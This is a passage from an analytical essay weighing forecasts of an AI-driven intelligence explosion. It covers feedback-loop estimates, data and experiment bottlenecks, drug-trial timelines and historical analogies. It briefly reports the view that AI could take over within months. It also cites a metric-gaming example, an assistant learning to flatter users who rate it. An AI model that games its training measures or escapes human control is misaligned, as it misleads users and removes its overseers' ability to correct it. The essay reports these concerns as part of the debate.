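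Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding more agents and chips will bring more friction and repetition. This is plausible when all the agents work on the same problem. A laboratory could instead give them different problems, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. It is still unclear how much of AI research can be divided into independent jobs. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the 88-hour run behind its announced proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. That number doesn't show how many agents the proof needed.

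### Cunningham and colleagues' model

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors took a less definite view in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of them summarized in a July note for METR (2026). The paper divides the feedback loop, in which better models speed up algorithmic progress and that progress leads to better models, into separate effects. The loop's overall strength depends on all of them, and the most uncertain is how much an increase in a model's ability speeds up algorithmic progress.

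They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last. Data or computing power could run short, or AI might become good at improving algorithms without becoming better at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their estimates of the model's parameters very loose and a first draft. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* lets readers change the numbers and see how the forecast changes, which is probably a better use of the model than relying on any single forecast.

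People define recursive self-improvement so differently that the economists avoid the term in their technical argument. They ask instead whether the feedback would produce "self-sustaining acceleration". Cunningham (2026) had earlier proposed, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, that agents can sustain their own research only if each generation can, without human input, improve the next by more than the previous generation did.

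That model compares ideas to apples, and some parts of AI research have more apples within easy reach than others. Agents can cheaply try many ways of prompting a model or improving the program that runs it. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, is harder to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. Agents might therefore greatly speed up one part of AI research, use up its easy improvements, and then slow to the pace of the rest. Using a single value of r for all AI software would leave out this possibility.

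### What changed in November

METR's report on Anthropic gave both sides new evidence on the strength of the loop. If other causes of growth hold steady, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − *s*). Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 gives a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times. Anthropic's speed-up of 1.7 times corresponds to a strength of 0.4. If AI caused the whole change, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, would correspond to strengths of about 0.2 and 0.7.

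If METR's central estimate is right, the loop at Anthropic is about twice as strong as the top of Naam's range. Naam could reply that agents became useful all at once and that the speed-up was a single jump. The formula also can't show that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because it assumes the pace has settled. It gives a strength below 1 for any finite speed-up, including one measured in the first year of an explosion.

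OpenAI's figures look more like Naam's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's public data since late 2024. If AI caused that whole difference, it sped up progress by 17 percent, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.15. But this compares one company's models with the best public models from all companies, which is weaker evidence than comparing OpenAI with its own past.

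Naam doesn't appear to have published a new figure for the loop since METR's report. In October he had called his calibration tentative and said people should keep updating it as the data change. Smith's November summary of the debate presents Naam's argument in its original form. Cunningham and his co-authors don't appear to have published a new calibration either, although they had said they would keep working on the model. They had never ruled out the kind of acceleration METR found.

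*Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, reports that Patel and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have shortened their timelines. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research by then at somewhat under 50 percent. These are judgements about when AI will reach certain levels of ability, and none is a new measurement of r.

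### Human research as a guide to automated research

Every estimate of r comes from a period in which people directed the research. Anyone who uses one to forecast an intelligence explosion has to assume that automated researchers will turn effort into progress at the same rate. Even the newest models offer little evidence on this. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people, although some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas with the company's coding agent.

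Automated research could have higher returns than human research, because AI systems can share everything they learn, read the whole literature and try thousands of variations that a person would find tedious. It could also have lower returns, if copies of the same system overlook the same things or choose their questions badly. An r of 1.2 estimated from human researchers could become 0.8 or 2 with automated ones, and the historical data don't show which is more likely. Even if r starts above 1, it has to stay there for the speed-up to sustain itself. The ten-trillionfold improvement that Forethought considers possible takes 43 doublings, and the easy ideas might run out after ten.

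The same objection applies to the sceptics. Naam claims that the loop is five to ten times too weak, but he extrapolates from how AI turned into progress in 2026, when people still directed the work, to a time when they may not. In his article on parallel agents, he shows how performance rises with up to 100 agents, then extends the curves to a billion, ten million times as many. He accepts that the data are thin and that the returns may change. Critics need such an extrapolation to put a number on the shortfall, but not to point out that nobody has shown r to be above 1.

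Companies could gather better evidence. For a few months, a company could randomly assign some research teams twice the computing power, others twice the number of agents, and others neither, then compare their progress. That would directly test whether agents can replace chips, at least for increases of that size. In a note for METR, Cunningham and a co-author write that companies could also release many more useful facts about AI's effect on their research, and list the ones they want.

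## Would faster AI research transform everything else?

Even if the speed-up sustains itself and AI systems soon do AI research far better than people, a forecast of a transformed world depends on two more assumptions, either of which could fail without the other. The first is that these systems will be good at other work. The second is that their skill will quickly change medicine, industry and the rest of the economy.

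Zvi explains that the AI Futures Project makes separate forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. After METR's report on Anthropic, the project's forecasters all thought the first would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that the second would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent, so they don't expect a long gap between the two.

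### From AI research to general ability

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer who expects automated researchers to do 50 times as much work as people, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. But in November he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI systems would match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he divided the argument into three claims: the results of AI research are easy to check, automating it could compress four or five years of progress into one, and the resulting systems could do almost any job.

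Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in other fields. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI announced its proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. He concedes that AI has progressed mostly in the parts of mathematics that are easy to verify. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, whereas an AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Trying huge numbers of combinations of known ideas is therefore more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

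His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks it could have been invented two years earlier, because its main ingredients were already known. But it is much easier to see afterwards which ingredients belonged together. Four techniques can be chosen from 50 known ones in 230,300 ways, too many to test at full scale. A persistent AI researcher would still need either good judgment about which combinations to try or small tests that predict full-scale results.

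In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem but can't edit his videos. He expects general ability to follow because learning methods spread so easily from one task to another. The transformer's inventors wanted to improve machine translation, but their design also worked for predicting text and generating images. Companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful in many other fields.

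### Who defines progress?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, since "climbing a metric involves defining it". Good judgment and useful advice are vague ideas, and a company must turn them into something it can score before it can train an AI on them. The AI may then learn to raise the score without doing what the company wanted. For example, an assistant that learns from users' ratings can learn to flatter them. Wu thinks that finding measures an AI can't game, and the data and training tasks to support them, is most of the work of making general AI.

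Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pre-training, researchers can calculate a model's loss on text held out of the training data. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. For example, a probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69. He also suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, counting the open mathematics problems it solves, and testing whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

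These measures are hard to fake, but they cover only part of what people mean by general ability. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it can run a clinical trial. The video game test comes closer to measuring general ability because it tests how fast a system learns something new. But games return a score within minutes, and many jobs don't give feedback that quickly. Passing the relativity test would be striking, but because it has only one question, it gives researchers little guidance until a model comes close.

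Wu's objection also concerned data, which Patel had studied with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how they compared the contributions of model-building recipes and training text to progress between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the seven recipes and seven collections, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They calculated that the newer text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

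Using the 2025 text and recipe together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about fifteenfold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate gains. Epoch researchers have estimated threefold progress a year for the field, or 729-fold over the same period. The study therefore seems to have captured only a small part of the progress, probably because its models were so small. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 30,000 times as much computing power to train as the study's largest models. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text, and that the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests, as their results do, that better data may explain most software progress.

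Patel concludes that automated researchers could improve data too, because the gains came from better methods for filtering text and generating synthetic text, and those methods don't require expertise outside AI. The study supports him on filtering. A researcher can try a filter, train a small model on the result and see whether the score rises. But Patel and Han didn't test methods for generating synthetic text, or data written by experts. Most of their collections were selected from the same copy of the web, and filtering can't add skills that nobody has written down.

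The study also gives Wu some support. Patel and Han couldn't rank their models by loss, the measure Wu offers as his clearest example, because the models had learned from different texts and any test text would have favoured some of them. They had to choose benchmarks instead, and they acknowledge that tests of coding or problem solving would have produced very different numbers. They therefore had to decide what counted as better before they could measure what they found to be the larger source of progress.

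### Practice outside the data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at whatever they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to practise most jobs. Programming is unusual because the text online includes the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps they took. A model can learn to write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows how customers will react to a product until someone offers it to them. Reed therefore expects general superintelligence to depend on slow and expensive use of AI in the real economy.

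Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that this objection confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, can train a network to master either game. Automated researchers could look for an algorithm that learns a new job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. If they found one, a few months of data might be enough.

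This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI will always need millions of examples of every job. AlphaZero was a favourable case, though, because it knew the rules and could play itself millions of times. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes the same observation about its predecessor AlphaGo, for which the game was the entire world. And a system that learns from few examples still has to wait for them. If a manager's decisions take six months to show results, ten rounds of trial and correction take five years, even for a very clever manager. But unlike a human manager, an AI could have a thousand copies working in a thousand companies and sharing what they learned, which would give each copy a thousand years' experience in a year. That would help most where the lessons from one company apply to the others and don't have to be learned in sequence.

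Forethought accepts that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion but argues that progress would still accelerate. If successive rounds of improvement would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and the shortage makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each round is still faster than the last. The argument assumes that the delay stays at 50 percent in every round, and it would fail if good data became harder to produce each time. Forethought also thinks a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research itself, partly because so little data demonstrates good research taste.

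### Thinking and experiments

Even an AI with general ability might take a long time to change the world. Kelly, in *Thinkism*, imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears in 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes an enthusiast's scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders some by email, and within days has them assembling into a nanodevice that builds more advanced ones. (Jones's objections to molecular machines apply to the last part.)

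Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly argues that simulations don't avoid the delay, because they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and finding out whether the omission matters requires tests in real time.

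The recent results in mathematics fit this argument fairly well. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) considers them real progress but knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would find uses once people understood them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly predicts that fields that depend on experiment will resist AI more than purely deductive ones.

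Kelly makes a good case against sudden change, but he also writes that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. He doesn't show how much faster science would become, and a forecaster who expects the change to take ten years rather than a day can accept nearly all of his argument.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, the human contribution would soon become negligible if AI's kept growing at anything like this rate. They also describe an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots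 build factories that make more robots.

Suppose human research effort would otherwise grow 4 percent a year, reaching 50 times its present level after a century. If doubling the effort doubles the pace, making that century's discoveries in a decade takes ten times the effort at every stage, or ten times today's effort at the start of the decade and 500 times by the end. If the pace rises only with the square root of effort, the figures become 100 and 5,000. An AI workforce that began by matching today's human researchers and grew twentyfold each year would pass 5,000 times today's effort in under three years.

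If research consisted only of thinking, the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would quite easily produce a century of progress in a decade. But research also needs laboratories, materials and patients. Suppose thinking can replace these only as poorly as labour replaces computing power in the first row of the earlier table. Unlimited thinking would then at most double the pace, and the century's progress would still take at least 50 years. Fields probably differ greatly in how well thinking can replace their other inputs. In medicine, the stages of the work are well documented.

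### How long would a new drug take?

*How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical durations for each stage of drug development. They count from when researchers have chosen a target, such as a protein that plays a part in the disease. The last column of the table assumes that AI designs the drug instantly and halves the time for the final application and review, which consist largely of writing and reading.

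| Stage | Typical time (years) | With much faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Find compounds that act on the target | 1.0 | 0 |
| Select the most promising ones | 1.5 | 0 |
| Refine them into a drug candidate | 2.0 | 0 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase I trial (safety, few people) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial (first evidence of benefit) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial (large comparison) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
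| Application, review and launch | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 8.25 |

These assumptions are generous, because chemists currently spend much of the first 4.5 years making and testing compounds. Even so, the drug would still take 61 percent as long as before. If AI also planned and analysed each trial instantly, shortening it by a quarter, 6.6 years would remain.

AI could achieve more by choosing better drugs to test. By the same paper's estimates, 54 percent of candidates pass Phase I, 34 percent of those pass Phase II, 70 percent of those pass Phase III, and regulators approve 91 percent of those that pass all three phases, so about 12 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. If better choices raised this to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce about four times as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Running a little over twice as many trials as well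 would raise the number of new drugs per year tenfold.

So medicine might get a century's worth of new drugs in the decade after the first of them finished their trials. They would differ from the drugs a century of research would have produced, because researchers use what they learn from patients' responses to one drug to design the next. A century has room for seven rounds of this at 13.5 years each, but a decade has room for only one at 8.25 years, and testing more drugs at once doesn't replace the missing rounds.

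### Simulation, parallel trials and robots

Defenders answer that AI would shorten the remaining stages too, and simulation has already replaced some experiments. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. It did this without imitating the folding process, so Kelly is wrong to suggest that a model must reproduce nature in full detail to be reliable. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and no comparable data exist for how whole patients respond to new drugs.

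So far, AI has shortened the early stages of drug development most. Insilico Medicine used it to find a target and a drug candidate for a lung disease in about 18 months, then had to put the drug through ordinary trials. Results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI passed Phase I 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate, and Phase II about 40 percent of the time, which is close to normal. Only ten had completed Phase II, so the true rate could be quite different, but the early evidence doesn't show that AI is much better at choosing drugs that work.

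The covid vaccines are better evidence that trials themselves can go faster. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and Pfizer and BioNTech had regulatory authorization for theirs by early December. Companies overlapped the trial phases and built up production before they had the results, while governments paid in advance. Most of the usual delay came from money and procedure, which people can change. But nearly all of those eleven months came after the design work, and researchers had already studied mRNA and related viruses for years. Covid was also spreading so fast that a trial with about 44,000 participants could record the 170 infections in its main analysis within a few months.

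Trials of drugs for slow diseases are harder to speed up. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, followed 1,795 people for 18 months. If the difference between treated and untreated patients grows steadily, it is only a third as large after six months, so a six-month trial would need nine times as many people, or about 16,000, to detect it with the same confidence. Even if a company could recruit that many patients, it wouldn't learn whether the benefit lasted or what side effects appeared later. A reliable early marker of the disease would help more, but researchers would first have to follow patients for years to find out whether it was reliable.

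Robots can work through the night and repeat a procedure exactly. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, so the robots had produced results faster than the laboratory could correctly interpret them. General-purpose robots are less advanced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects them to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed during 2027. Even very good robots could speed up only the steps that people now do by hand, not processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

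### AI as a normal technology

The drug example ends when regulators approve the drug, but doctors still have to prescribe it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this last step, putting a new technology to use, is usually slow. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect enormous effects, but over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. Faster AI research directly speeds up the invention of methods. Product development and adoption depend on how quickly developers can learn from real use and how quickly people, companies and laws can change.

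Electricity is their main historical example. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did little to raise productivity in American factories for almost 40 years. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little by itself. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and different training.

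Smith describes a less gradual process, based on economic research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. He writes that a technology usually becomes worth adopting for a particular use once it passes a threshold of usefulness, then quickly raises productivity in that use. If AI follows this pattern, steady progress in its abilities could produce a long series of sudden local changes. AI might also cross the threshold for many uses at around the same time, since one model can do many jobs.

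New companies can also avoid the delay of reorganizing old ones. Reed suggests that AI companies might enter other industries rather than wait for existing firms to adopt their products. An AI company could design its own accountancy firm around AI from the start, as later factory owners did with electric motors. The firm would still need customers who trusted it, and a drug company built this way would still need patients for its trials.

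Narayanan and Kapoor's history is a better guide to systems that people must choose, buy and learn to use than to systems that could manage their own introduction. Nobody has tested the second kind, so neither the 40 years of electrification nor the 11 months of the covid vaccines is a reliable estimate of how long their introduction would take. Erdil's forecasts allow for a long delay. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

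## Does the unpredictability of research rescue the forecast?

Nobody has shown that faster AI research would sustain itself or quickly transform the rest of the economy. Defenders of the forecast reply that nobody has shown the opposite either, and that research has often surprised the experts. On their view, a critic who says the feedback is too weak or the data too scarce is describing the methods of 2026, which a discovery next year could change. They often support this with stories of eminent scientists who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived.

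### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that hopes of using atomic energy were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and then, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass would release energy on an industrial scale. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) dates this idea to 12 September 1933 and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

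Accounts of Rutherford's words differ. In one version, he said only that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The press cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) has no such qualification and reports that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. The qualified statement was true in 1933 and would have been wrong only if taken as a forecast.

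Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved as he needed. The patent he filed in 1934 relied largely on beryllium and on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed, and the reactions it describes would not have worked. The reactor of 1942 ran instead on uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938, although the American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. A physicist would have had good reasons to dismiss the patent in 1935. Szilard's early work became useful after the discovery of fission, because he already knew what to look for.

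The story shows that a true statement about present methods can be a poor guide to what people will be able to do in ten years, and that it can be useful to think about a technology before anyone can build it. It doesn't show that Szilard's idea was likely to work when he had it. But he had identified a condition that physicists could test, that each reaction had to cause more than one further reaction on average. Self-improving AI has to meet a similar condition. Physicists counted the neutrons from uranium in 1939, but nobody has yet made the equivalent measurement for automated research.

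Nuclear physics also provides an example of a prediction that was too optimistic. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. Seventy years later there is still no fusion power station. If we collect only mistaken dismissals, we can't tell whether they are more common than mistaken promises.

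### Clarke's law and the missing fire alarm

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such stories into a rule in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke based this rule on examples he had chosen himself, including experts who had dismissed aeroplanes and space flight.

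Clarke's first law is about what is possible and doesn't predict when it will happen. Bhabha may yet prove right that controlled fusion power is possible, but he was badly wrong about when it would come. The law is also little help against Thorstad or Naam, who don't call an intelligence explosion impossible. Defenders less often quote the corollary Isaac Asimov later added. It says that if the public rallies with great fervour behind an idea that distinguished elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

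Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more careful argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look panicky in front of others. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

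Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no fire alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, at best, act too late to help much.

Yudkowsky's historical examples concern timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to a discovery can be so wrong, outsiders who feel that AGI is decades away should put little trust in that feeling.

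He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked about every task, and they gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled estimate for either.

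At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems reached about 90 percent on a version of that test in the summer of 2019, less than a year after the two-year period ended, so the second forecast was correct.

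The essay is a good answer to anyone who confidently puts AGI decades away, but it doesn't support a forecast that AGI is near. Yudkowsky writes that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence "beyond a one- or two-year horizon". He also doubts that most claims that AGI is near or far away rest on any model of progress.

### What unpredictability rules out

Karl Popper made the most general argument against predicting discoveries, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already. So nobody can predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge. Popper thought calculating machines couldn't predict their own future results either.

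If the argument is sound, it counts against both sides. An intelligence explosion depends on discoveries about how to build AI, so nobody can know whether one will happen by 2030. Research can also uncover obstacles. For example, nineteenth-century scientists who studied heat and engines discovered the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion machines.

But Popper's argument allows some forecasts of progress. For decades, chip makers correctly predicted that they would keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, although they had not yet invented the designs they would need. They could forecast the rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries would be. Extending METR's trend in time horizons is the same kind of forecast.

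Popper also warned against treating trends as laws. A law of nature always holds, he argued, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which might continue for centuries and then change within a decade. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil and others who present exponential growth as a law of history. He concludes that such predictions "aren't scientific by any means". That is fair to a supposed law of accelerating returns, but too harsh on a forecast that gives a date and a measure, because events can prove such a forecast wrong, which is Popper's own standard for a scientific claim.

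Showing that an outcome is "not ruled out" is also much easier than showing that it is likely. Nobody can rule out that an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027, that one will begin in the 2040s, or that none will ever begin, but at most one of these can be more likely than not. In a passage Perone quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that being able to picture a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". His examples of futures that had not come about included domed cities and commuting by jet pack.

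Ajeya Cotra draws a more modest conclusion from the unpredictability of research. In a February 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that for the first time she sees no solid trend that would rule out the full automation of AI research soon. She gives it about a 10 percent chance by the end of the year. Her uncertainty keeps her from putting the chance near zero, but she doesn't treat it as a reason to expect full automation.

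### From "if" to "when"

Nordmann's 2007 paper *If and Then* describes how a possibility can gradually come to look like a certainty. It criticizes what he calls speculative ethics, mainly in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A typical argument supposes that a technology might one day do something remarkable, then describes consequences that demand attention now. As people discuss the consequences, they stop asking whether the technology will ever exist and begin to assume it will. Nordmann thought this was wasteful as well as illogical, because people have a limited supply of ethical concern, and concern about incredible futures leaves less for present problems.

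Something similar happened in September 2026, when more than 20 researchers published a warning about automated AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "could" in its main claim. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported the researchers as saying that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will" create an explosion, though he adds later in the article that they consider one far from certain.

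The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She is right that people have to think about some technologies before they exist. They can avoid the mistake Nordmann described if they keep track of the probabilities throughout the argument. If an explosion has a 10 percent chance, and would lead to a loss of human control in 30 percent of cases, then the chance of losing control this way is 3 percent. That may be alarming enough without anyone pretending that the explosion is certain.

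### Preparing for a modest probability

A better version of the reply needs only a modest probability. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts a conversation between Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if people may die of it. The chain reaction of 1942 doesn't prove Fermi's number wrong, since about one in ten events given a 10 percent chance should happen. Rabi objected to treating 10 percent as a reason to ignore the matter.

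Chan and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) says in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper comes from a programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge.

They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an explosion through better software alone. They cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI systems can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

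They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and it doesn't measure how well so many researchers would work together.

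To estimate the pace of progress, they use the growth model described earlier, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They average the parameters across the fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the pace reaches ten times today's after about a year and a half, when progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

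This result depends heavily on r. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 1.2, the lowest of the three central estimates, reaching ten times the pace takes about two and a half years. If r is 1.07, it takes about seven years and 48 doublings, more than the 43 that Forethought thinks physical limits allow. If r is below 1, progress slows. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

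The paper concedes a good deal. Its assessment of the main obstacles is as follows.

| Obstacle | Assessment by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Would probably not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Computing power for experiments | Mixed evidence; could prevent an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs |
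| Training data | Depends on the field, and may hold back those where feedback is slow or costly |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough; no data on which tasks will remain |
| Slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more | No direct evidence |

They also write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up other technology, they write, because experiments and supply chains take time. They conclude that a coherent route to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They explain how it would work and which measurements would count against it, so their claim is stronger than "not ruled out", but they never say how probable it is.

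They ask governments for three things. The first is information from companies about how much of their research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and which incidents their internal systems cause. The second is ways to slow or steer an explosion, such as limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, tools to check compliance with international agreements, and the ability to pause particular research workloads. The third is preparation for the effects, including emergency plans and better medical defences against engineered viruses.

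Whether such measures are worthwhile depends on more than the chance of an explosion. If *p* is that chance, D is the damage an explosion would do, *s* is the share of the damage that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing, then preparation pays if

p × s × D > C.

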